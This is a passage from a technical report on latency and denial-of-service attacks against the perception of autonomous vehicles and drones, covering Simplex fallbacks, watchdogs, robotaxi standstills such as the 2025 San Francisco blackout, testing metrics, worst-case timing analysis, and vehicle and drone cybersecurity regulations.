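| Worst delay before the switch | Distance needed at 10 m/s | Highest safe speed with 8 m of view |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.3 m | 11.3 m/s |
| 0.05 s | 7.3 m | 10.5 m/s |
| 0.1 s | 8.3 m | 9.8 m/s |
| 0.2 s | 10.6 m | 8.3 m/s |

With a delay of 0.1 seconds, the drone would have to start braking before it could see the wall, so it has to fly slower or use a faster monitor.

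The worst-case delay is the sum of several smaller delays. If the monitor treats a result as late after 60 ms, checks every 10 ms and needs 5 ms to switch, the total is 75 ms. If the last measured distance to the wall was already 30 ms old, the total rises to 105 ms.

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a more general method, which shrinks the recoverable region by a margin based on how fast the vehicle's state can change and how long one control step lasts. *SOTER* (2018), a programming framework for robots, expresses the margin as time. Its monitor checks at least once every $\Delta$ seconds and switches to the safety controller if the robot could leave the safe region within $2\Delta$. A robot that passes one check has at least $2\Delta$ left, so it has at least $\Delta$ left at the next. A monitor that checks less often has to switch earlier,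 so the safety controller drives more of the time.

### How long a watchdog should wait

A watchdog is a timer that triggers a fallback unless a program resets it in time. A short timeout catches delays early but also reacts to harmless ones. LaneNet, the lane-finding network described earlier, finished within 160 ms on more than 95% of runs but took up to 340 ms. If it ran 10 times a second, a 160 ms timeout could trigger the fallback as often as every two seconds without an attack. A timeout just above 340 ms would not have triggered it in those measurements, but a car at 15 m/s travels about 5 m in that time.

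A vehicle can respond in stages to avoid choosing between the two. It could slow down slightly after 160 ms and begin to stop after 340 ms. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that some designs combine several fallback layers to make the system less cautious than with a single fallback controller.

The watchdog also has to check the age of the sensor data behind each command. A controller that runs every 30 ms can keep resetting its watchdog while it steers by a camera frame from two seconds ago. Each command therefore needs to include the time at which the sensor recorded the data. This check would still miss a fresh but nearly empty list of objects, such as the one TrackShield produced under attack.

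### A drone that recovered in flight

ContainerDrone, the quadcopter from the 2018 memory-attack test in the previous section, was an early demonstration of Simplex against denial of service. Chen and colleagues ran its main controller inside a software container, which isolates programs from the rest of the computer. The safety controller and monitor ran outside the container on the same Raspberry Pi 3. The attacker controlled the container but could not break out of it.

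The container had one of the four processor cores, and programs inside it could not raise their own priority. The researchers also limited its memory traffic and packet rate. The container received copies of the sensor data and normally returned motor commands 400 times a second. The monitor switched to the safety controller if those commands stopped for too long, or if the drone's tilt or heading strayed too far from its target.

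| Test in flight | What happened |
|---|---|
| Memory attack without MemGuard | The drone drifted and crashed |
| Memory attack with MemGuard | The drone swayed briefly, then steadied |
| Packet flood from the container | The drone flew in widening circles until the safety controller took over and steadied it |
| Attacker shut down the main controller | The monitor detected the missing commands and switched to the safety controller |

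The flood is a good argument for monitoring the drone's movement as well as its messages. The growing error in the drone's attitude triggered the takeover, but a simple timeout might never have done so because packets kept arriving.

The crash shows that a safety controller needs protection too. The attacking program was the only one in the container during the memory test, so the controller outside must have been flying the drone. The drone crashed anyway, because the attack slowed the memory that the container and the controller shared.

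Chen and colleagues don't report testing a processor attack in flight. They measured processor use with the container idle, and every core was at least 95% free, about the same as without a container. With a virtual machine, the cores were only 77% to 86% free. These measurements show that containers use little processor time, but not whether the limits on cores and priorities would stop an attack.

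The drone was also holding a fixed position indoors, where external motion-capture cameras tracked its position. The researchers show one flight per test and do not give the monitor's thresholds. The safety controller had no obstacle avoidance, so the tests provide little evidence about what would happen if a drone lost perception while flying fast among trees.

### Tests with neural controllers

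In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) applied the design to neural network controllers. They used a hypervisor, software that divides one computer into isolated virtual machines. The networks ran in one virtual machine, and the safety controller and monitor ran in the other, the only one that could operate the motors.

Their first system was a motor-driven pendulum that balances upright. The monitor ran every 2 ms and checked whether the network had delivered a new command. It also combined the pendulum's angles and speeds into one number:

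$$I = x^{T} P x$$

Here $x$ lists the two angles and two speeds, and the matrix $P$ sets how much each combination of them counts. The number is 0 when the pendulum is perfectly balanced and 1 at the edge of the region from which the safety controller can recover. The safety controller takes over at 1 and keeps control until the number falls below 0.1. Without that gap, control could switch back and forth many times a second when the pendulum is near the edge.

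When the researchers pushed the pendulum hard, the safety controller took over and brought it back. To check the estimated region, they sampled points on its edge in simulation and varied the model's parameters by 5%. The pendulum recovered from every point they tested. A strict guarantee would also require predicting the next state, but they left this out because the estimate was already cautious and the computer had little time to spare. A full round from sensor to network and back took up to 3.976 ms of the 4 ms available, so an extra 25 microseconds could have made a command late.

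The second system was a small wheeled rover with a top speed of about 3 m/s. Its safety controller limited the speed to 1.5 m/s near an obstacle and 1 m/s when closer, and stopped the rover if it came closer still. A person then had to confirm that the rover could continue. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the controller triggered a stop within one lidar period of 100 ms. They also simulated an intruder who doubled the network's speed commands. The safety controller reduced these commands near the walls, so the rover completed its course.

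Nesti and colleagues did not overload the networks in either system. Their monitor can detect a late command, but the tests do not show whether the vehicle would recover from a sustained delay attack.

### Why a second copy may fail too

A backup protects only against failures that it doesn't share. If a pattern on a wall makes a detector produce 20,000 false boxes, a second copy of that detector will produce them too and will also run late, even on its own computer.

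| Backup | Pattern in the scene | Malicious program on the main computer |
|---|---|---|
| Same model on the same computer | Late too | Probably late too |
| Same model on a second computer | Late too | Still on time |
| Different model with the same camera, on a second computer | May be on time | Still on time |
| Simple lidar or radar check on a second computer | Probably on time | Still on time |

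The last column assumes that the intruder can't reach the second computer or flood the connection between them.

*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends using different algorithms or types of sensor because learned components often share faults that duplicating them doesn't remove. ContainerDrone's two controllers were less varied than its design suggests, since both ran the open-source autopilot PX4 and a flaw in it could have affected both.

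Attack patterns transferred poorly between models in the EVADE tests, which gives some support to using a different model for the backup. But an attacker who knows about the backup can prepare one pattern that works on both models, as Phantom Sponges did for three.

A different sensor is harder to overload with the same pattern. The rover's main controller used a camera and lidar, while its safety controller used only lidar. The software reduced each scan to three distances, one straight ahead and one at 45 degrees on each side. This takes about the same time however many objects are in view, so false objects can't add much work. The lidar still has to detect the obstacle, and in the simulated DetStorm attack it failed to in rain.

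Most Simplex designs switch between controllers, which doesn't help if both controllers rely on the same late list of objects. Synergistic Simplex therefore applies the Simplex idea to perception, and lets the learned and safety components work together instead of only replacing one with the other.

### Hovering, landing and stopping

A multi-rotor drone can hover while it waits for perception to recover, but it has to stop first, which takes 1.25 seconds in the wall example. It also needs a position estimate to hover in place. If that comes from the overloaded computer, the drone may stay level but drift into a building. Hovering also drains the battery, so a long attack eventually forces a landing. Landing at once limits the time in the air, but the ground below could be a road or a crowd. A fixed-wing drone can't hover, so it has to circle or glide.

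A car's usual fallback is a minimal-risk stop, which aims to leave the car where it endangers people least. Stopping in the lane is simplest because the car only has to brake and follow a path it already knows. Pulling over is often safer for other traffic, but the car has to check that the neighbouring lane or kerb is clear, which may require the perception that has just failed.

With each normal plan, a planner can store a stopping path that ends on road the sensors recently detected as clear. If the next plan is late, the car follows the stored path without any new inference. With 40 m of clear road, a car at 15 m/s that brakes gently, at 3 m/s², has only 0.17 seconds to detect the delay and start braking, the same margin as on the slippery road in the stopping-distance example. Harder braking allows more time but raises the risk that the driver behind will not stop in time. The stored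 path can't account for a pedestrian who steps out after the last good frame, so a simple obstacle sensor should keep running during the stop.

### Overloading or exploiting the fallback

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* points out that Simplex works only if the monitor and safety controller run in every control cycle. The original design protects against faults in the main controller, but not against another program taking processor time from these two components. They therefore need the reserved processor time and memory limits described in the previous section, or their own computer.

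The monitor's own calculations can also slow it down. Some designs prove at run time that each proposed action is safe, giving the main controller more freedom than fixed limits do. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* warns that these proofs can miss their deadlines on small computers. If crowded scenes lengthen the calculation, an attacker could delay both the detector and the monitor with the same pattern. A fixed formula such as the pendulum's avoids this. Calculating it took less than 0.4 microseconds in the tests by Nesti and colleagues.

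An attacker may also want the fallback to take over. A working safety mechanism can then strand the vehicle, as in the attacks that make a planner stop. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) requires the safety controller to stay in charge for a minimum time, so that the vehicle is stable before the main controller returns. If that time were five seconds, an attacker could keep the vehicle in fallback permanently by causing a 0.2-second delay every five seconds, or 4% of the time. A shorter minimum would let the attacker cause repeated switches instead. The vehicle could count recent fallbacks and, after several, end the trip at a safe place.

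A fallback that depends on people has limited capacity too. Suppose 50 remote operators each need 30 seconds per request, so they can answer 100 requests a minute. If 150 arrive each minute, the queue grows by 50 a minute. After 20 minutes, 1,000 cars are waiting and a new request takes about 10 minutes to reach an operator, even if every car's computer is running on time.

### The San Francisco blackout

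A queue of this kind formed without an attack in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 30% of the city and switched off many traffic lights. Waymo's account of the blackout, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), explains that the company's cars treat dark signals as four-way stops but sometimes ask for remote confirmation. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and some cars blocked traffic while they waited.

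According to the county transportation authority's (SFCTA) summary of a March 2026 hearing on the blackout, more than 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes, and people had to retrieve vehicles by hand in at least 63 cases. The stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. The surge also slowed Waymo's hotline for emergency services, so the people trying to clear the cars had trouble reaching the company.

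Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the problem appeared to be an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The cars responded to uncertainty as designed, but the support operation couldn't handle so many of them at once. Waymo declined to tell the hearing how many cars it has per remote operator, so outsiders can't calculate how large a surge it could handle.

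The backlog resembles the one GateDrain creates, with human operators in place of a cloud model. A normal number of cars sent far more requests than usual because each was uncertain about its surroundings. A rate limit would have shortened the queue, but the refused cars would still have needed a safe way to continue. Waymo instead began giving its cars information about power outages so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively, and introduced a system to handle the most urgent problems first.

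Answering requests in order may not clear a jam either. Some robotaxis were blocking others during the blackout, according to an analysis published by Stanford CIS, a centre at Stanford Law School. If an operator helps a car in the middle of such a queue, it still can't move until the car in front does.

### Other robotaxi standstills

In a July 2025 prank, 50 people ordered Waymos to one dead-end street without interfering with the driving software. SFist (2025) reports that Waymo charged each person $5 for not taking the ride. The dispatch system could have prevented this by limiting how many cars it sent there.

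Crowds and traffic caused the gridlock on 4 July 2026. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that dozens of Waymos stalled after the fireworks at the Golden Gate Bridge. Several ran out of battery, and crews had to tow them. Waymo told Gazetteer SF that unplanned road closures had contributed. KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026) quotes the mayor's complaint that the cars had struggled with the growing traffic even before the fireworks began. These accounts do not establish a detailed technical cause or report an attack. The dead batteries show that a stopped car can't wait indefinitely, since its computers and sensors keep using power.

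In another incident that was not an attack, several Waymos stalled in San Francisco in November 2026 because heavy rain had flooded the streets, according to Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026).

The cause of the largest comparable failure outside San Francisco is less clear. On 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Apollo Go, Baidu's ride service, stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan, China. In a Reuters report in The Express Tribune (2026), a traffic police officer put the number at 100 or more, and the police blamed a "system failure". *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技, reports that the cars made a minimal-risk stop where they were because they had lost contact with Baidu's cloud service. It also reports several rear-end collisions and a passenger stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours.

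That explanation is not an official finding. When limited service resumed in August, Baidu had still not disclosed what triggered the failure, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). An attack on the cloud service could have had the same effect, but none of these reports contains evidence of one.

If the cars did stop because they lost contact with the cloud, the fallback caused much of the danger. A car with working cameras and an onboard planner could have driven to a safer place before stopping. A draft Chinese national standard, completed in June 2026, would require the driving system to control the car sensibly by itself when communication is unstable or remote help fails.

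## How can a manufacturer show that the damage is bounded?

A fallback only helps if it takes over in time, so a manufacturer needs evidence that covers the whole path from the attacker's input to the vehicle's movement. Its claim about the damage an attack can do also has to be specific enough to disprove. A carmaker might claim that a pattern projected onto a wall can make its car stop, but can't make it hit a stationary obstacle when driving at up to 15 m/s on a dry road.

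In their survey, Gu and colleagues call a test end-to-end only if the attack's workload passes through at least two kinds of stage and the testers measure both computing resource use and the final outcome, such as collisions or completed trips. They found no defence shown to bound an attack in such a test. TrackShield came closest, but it left its re-identification step unprotected.

### A test from attacker to outcome

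A test that meets this standard could have six steps:

1. Declare the attacker's entry point, knowledge of the model and its defences, and number of attempts.
2. Measure the normal latency of each stage on the vehicle's own computer, with all the usual programs running, on both quiet and crowded roads. Timestamps from sensor to actuator also capture the waiting between stages.
3. Raise the load on each stage to its configured limit. If a tracker admits 40 detections, test it with 40, then offer it more to check that the cap holds.
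4. Load several stages to their limits at once.
5. Let the late outputs drive the vehicle, first in simulation and then on a closed track. Record when the fallback took over and where the vehicle stopped, or how fast it was moving when it hit something.
6. End the attack and keep recording until the vehicle drives normally again.

Testers can carry out the third step without a working attack by inserting artificial boxes between the detector and NMS, as Monteuuis and colleagues did to time NMS. This prevents a poorly designed attack pattern from making the system look safer than it is. But many attack patterns also hide real objects, which artificial boxes don't do, so the closed-loop tests should include attack patterns too, some of them designed to get past the vehicle's defences.

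Gu and colleagues warn against choosing the baseline for normal operation by a quantity that the attack changes. If an attack lengthens a planner's answer from 20 tokens to 400, testers who compared it with ordinary 400-token answers would find no slowdown. Testers also learn little about other images by timing the same image repeatedly, so ten attack patterns timed 100 times each are ten independent samples, not 1,000.

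### What to report

For each frame $i$, lateness is the amount by which its result misses the deadline:

$$\tau_i = \max(0,\, f_i - d_i)$$

As in the formula for slack, $f_i$ is the finishing time and $d_i$ the deadline. A result that arrives on time has a lateness of zero. Most of the measures below come from the survey's recommendations:

| Measure | Definition | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
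| Rise in deadline misses | Share of frames late under attack, minus the normal share | Late results become common |
| 99th-percentile lateness | Lateness that 99% of frames don't exceed | Some results are very late |
| Longest run of misses | Most consecutive frames that miss their deadlines | The vehicle goes too long without a correction |
| Maximum age of data | Age of the oldest sensor reading behind any command | The software drops frames, which then have no latency |
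| Recovery time | Time from the end of the attack until latency and driving are normal | A backlog or false tracks outlast the attack |
| Accuracy lost to the defence | Change in accuracy when the defence is on, with and without an attack | The system is punctual but misses pedestrians |

Gu and colleagues prefer the absolute rise in the rate of missed deadlines to a ratio. At 20 frames a second, a 50-fold increase from 0.1% to 5% adds about one late frame a second, while a sixfold increase from 10% to 60% adds ten. A ratio is also undefined for a system that normally misses no deadlines, which should be true of any well-designed system.

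A high percentile of lateness can hide a dangerous failure. Suppose testers make 20 runs of 1,000 frames each, at 20 frames a second, and the only late results are for 150 consecutive frames in one run. Those are 0.75% of all frames, so the 99th-percentile lateness is zero, yet in that run the vehicle went 7.5 seconds without an on-time result. Testers therefore also need to report the largest number of consecutive late frames, and to state whether a percentile is calculated over frames or over whole runs.

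### Why a slowdown factor misleads

A slowdown factor alone can't show whether a vehicle will miss a deadline, because that also depends on how much slack the pipeline had and what share of its time the slowed stage normally takes. The factor also depends on the baseline. LaneNet, the lane-finding network described earlier, averaged 82 ms but took up to 340 ms. An attack that made every frame take 340 ms would turn an occasional delay into a constant one. It would be a 4.1-fold slowdown compared with the average, but no slowdown compared with the slowest ordinary frame.

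A small relative increase in energy use can be a large absolute increase. Gu and colleagues cite a study of spiking neural networks, which compute with brief pulses to save energy. In that study, the model with the smallest relative increase, 9%, had the largest absolute increase in energy per inference because it used the most energy to begin with.

Testers can make their results easier to compare by measuring the amount of work as well as the running time. For example, they can count the candidates that enter NMS, which doesn't depend on the processor's speed.

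Gu and colleagues also recommend reporting the resources an attack requires, including those spent on failed attempts. Designing a pattern may take weeks, while displaying it again takes almost no effort. An attack that requires a lot of resources can still be dangerous, since someone who wants to cause one particular crash may be willing to spend them.

### Why limits on single stages don't add up

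Every stage can meet its own deadline while the vehicle reacts too late. In many systems, each stage runs on its own timer and reads the newest data available. If something happens just after a stage has read its input, that stage won't notice until its next run. For stages with periods $T_i$ and response times $R_i$, the longest reaction time is at most

$$L = \sum_i (T_i + R_i)$$

For example:

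| Stage | Period | Longest response time | Contribution to reaction time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 100 ms | 80 ms | 180 ms |
| Planning | 100 ms | 50 ms | 150 ms |
| Control | 30 ms | 5 ms | 35 ms |
| Total | | 135 ms | 365 ms |

Each stage finishes before its next run, but the vehicle can take 0.365 seconds to react. That is more than twice the 0.17 seconds available to the car on a slippery road in the stopping-distance example. A manufacturer therefore has to start from the physical limit on reaction time and divide it among the stages, including the time data spends waiting.

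The response times must also hold when all the stages are busy. A tracker that takes 10 ms alone may take much longer while NMS competes with it for memory. Caps also don't limit some work, such as sorting the candidates before the cap applies and copying them between processors. Gu and colleagues warn that an attacker could stay just below every cap and still overload the whole pipeline.

In a system with several models, the attacker may also be able to choose which of them run. AESOP increased the number of calculations by a factor of 2,407 by steering inputs along the path that required the most computation, compared with a factor of 117 when it attacked only the most vulnerable model. Testing one model at a time would have missed most of that increase.

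Gu and colleagues propose setting a budget for the whole pipeline, in addition to the caps on each stage, and dropping less important work as the total approaches that budget. In the research they reviewed, they found no system with a guaranteed end-to-end response time under attack.

### Proving, measuring and searching

Engineers can look for a stage's worst-case execution time by analysing the program, timing it, or searching for inputs that slow it down.

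Static timing analysis calculates an upper limit on a program's running time without running it. The analysis tool maps every path through the code, finds the maximum number of times each loop can repeat, and uses a model of the processor to bound the time for each piece of code. It then finds the slowest path. Suppose a cap limits NMS to 1,000 candidates, and the tool calculates that each comparison takes at most 20 nanoseconds. NMS then needs at most 499,500 comparisons, which take about 10 ms. Without the cap, NMS might have to process all 25,200 of YOLOv5's guesses, and the limit would be about 6.4 seconds, which is too long to be useful.

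The result is a proof only if the processor model is correct. Gu and colleagues note that a correct model is especially difficult to build for graphics processors, where competing programs, caches and changes in clock speed all affect running time. A cautious model can also give a limit far above any running time the hardware would reach.

Engineers can measure running times on the real hardware, but the slowest run they observe may not be the slowest possible. If $n$ independent runs produce no missed deadline, they can be 95% confident that the chance of a miss is below about $3/n$. After 30,000 frames, or 25 minutes at 20 frames a second, that limit is 1 in 10,000, which still allows a miss about every eight minutes on average. Successive frames also resemble each other, so they provide less evidence than independent ones would. An attacker can also change the mix of scenes, so Gu and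 colleagues consider it unsafe to rely on a worst-case time based on harmless inputs when an attacker can influence a stage's workload.

Automated search generates inputs, keeps those that take longest to process, alters them and tests them again. ADPerf, for example, altered lidar scans to slow Apollo's perception. Search can find slow cases that ordinary driving would rarely produce, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists.

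| Method | What the result means | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Static analysis | The true worst case is no higher, if the model is correct | Difficult on complex chips, and often too cautious |
| Measurement | The true worst case is at least this high | Misses rare or hostile inputs |
| Automated search | The true worst case is at least this high, and usually closer to it | May overlook the slowest input |

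Search and static analysis work best together. If search finds an input that takes 38 ms to process and static analysis gives an upper limit of 64 ms, the true worst case lies between them, so the manufacturer can't yet show that the system always meets a 50 ms deadline. The manufacturer could then lower a cap on the workload until the calculated limit is below 50 ms.

A manufacturer can also avoid proving a time limit for perception by running the monitor and safety controller on a separate, simple processor. Static analysis then only has to cover those two components. The manufacturer could show that the safety controller takes over within, say, 75 ms of a missed result, however long the neural network takes. It would still have to show that the vehicle can stop safely from that point.

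### What the rules for road vehicles require

The main international rule on vehicle cybersecurity is UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025). It applies to cars, vans, trucks, buses, trailers and motorcycles with at least one electronic control unit, in countries that have adopted it, which do not include the United States. Manufacturers must assess the risks to each type of vehicle, protect against them and test the protection before approval. The approval authority also tests a sample of the measures, concentrating on high risks.

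An annex lists threats that every manufacturer must consider. Several concern denial of service:

| Item | Threat | Required response |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | An attack stops a server that vehicles rely on | Security controls, and recovery measures for critical servers |
| 8.1 | A large amount of garbage data overwhelms the vehicle's information system | Detect and recover |
| 8.2 | An attacker blocks messages between vehicles | Detect and recover |
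| 13.1 | An attack on an update server or network blocks critical updates | Same as for item 2.1 |
| 24.1 | A flood on the internal network, or a high rate of messages to a control unit, disrupts the vehicle | Detect and recover |

The list describes floods and blocked messages but not an ordinary-sized input that takes unusually long to process. Manufacturers must still consider "any other relevant risk", which could include a projected pattern that overloads NMS. The listed measure against a Sybil attack is to store cryptographic keys securely, which would not limit how much work a car with valid keys could cause.

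The regulation sets no time limit for detecting an attack, recovering from it or stopping the vehicle. It requires the manufacturer to have processes that address threats "within a reasonable timeframe" and to report on its monitoring at least once a year. A manufacturer could therefore comply without publishing a deadline for perception. The regulation does require it to keep data that helps investigators analyse attacks, and a record of each stage's latency would help.

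A 2022 workshop on the regulation concluded that the annex should not become a checklist, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2022). The regulation mentions the industry standards ISO/SAE 21434 and ISO 26262 only in a footnote, among its examples of what assessors should know.

ISO/SAE 21434 describes how to manage cybersecurity throughout a vehicle's life. Engineers identify what needs protection, rate the harm if it loses confidentiality, integrity or availability, and estimate how feasible each attack is. Denial of service is a loss of availability. *UN R155 compliance*, a guide from the vehicle-security company VicOne, recommends using the standard to build the management system that the UN regulation requires. The standard leaves the timing limits to the manufacturer.

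ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, not deliberate attacks, but it requires freedom from interference, which means that a fault in one software component must not make another violate a safety requirement. The standard's examples of timing faults include blocked execution, livelock and incorrect allocation of processor time. A vision program that takes processor time from the brake controller would be such a fault, whether the cause was an attack or a bug.

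The standard also defines a fault-tolerant time interval, the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism responds. The standard sets no single value, so engineers have to work out the interval for each hazard. The stopping-distance formula is one way to estimate it for late obstacle detection.

### What the rules for drones require

Under Part 107, the current US drone rule, most commercial drones need an individual waiver to fly beyond the operator's sight, as CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed Part 108 in August 2025 to make such flights routine. The final rule was due by 7 December 2026 but was still under White House review on 3 December, according to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026).

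The proposal would require manufacturers to protect drones from "intentional unauthorized electronic interactions". *Hacker No Fly Zone* (2025), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, explains that this term covers malware and other cyberattacks but not physical attacks or electromagnetic jamming. In a separate proposal for large airplanes, published in the Federal Register (2024), the FAA defined the same term to include "denial" and "disruption". A flood of messages would therefore probably count, but a printed pattern in front of the camera might be excluded as a physical attack.

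The proposal would leave the choice of cybersecurity standard open. Crowell & Moring list reporting deadlines but no response times for the aircraft, although the fast drone in the stopping-distance example has 0.18 seconds to respond. Operators would have 96 hours to report a cybersecurity incident that caused a loss of control, and manufacturers 10 days to report a hazard they had identified in one of their models.

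The EU's product rules for drones, which are separate from its rules for operating them, are in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/945* (2019). Drones in classes C2 (under 4 kg) and C3 (under 25 kg) generally need a data link protected against unauthorised access. If the link fails, they must have a predictable way to restore it or end the flight with less risk to others. These requirements address a lost connection, but an overloaded vision computer can fail while the connection still works. The product rules set no deadline for onboard inference.

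Since July 2026, the EU has also had new rules on which drone incidents operators must report, according to Unmanned Airspace's *European Union updates incident mandatory reporting mechanism, extending drones and U-space coverage* (2026). The draft rules covered information-security incidents that affect how a system functions, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on amendment to Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1018* (2026). Incident reports could help show whether attackers are delaying inference outside the laboratory, but only if drones record enough timing data for operators to recognise an attack.
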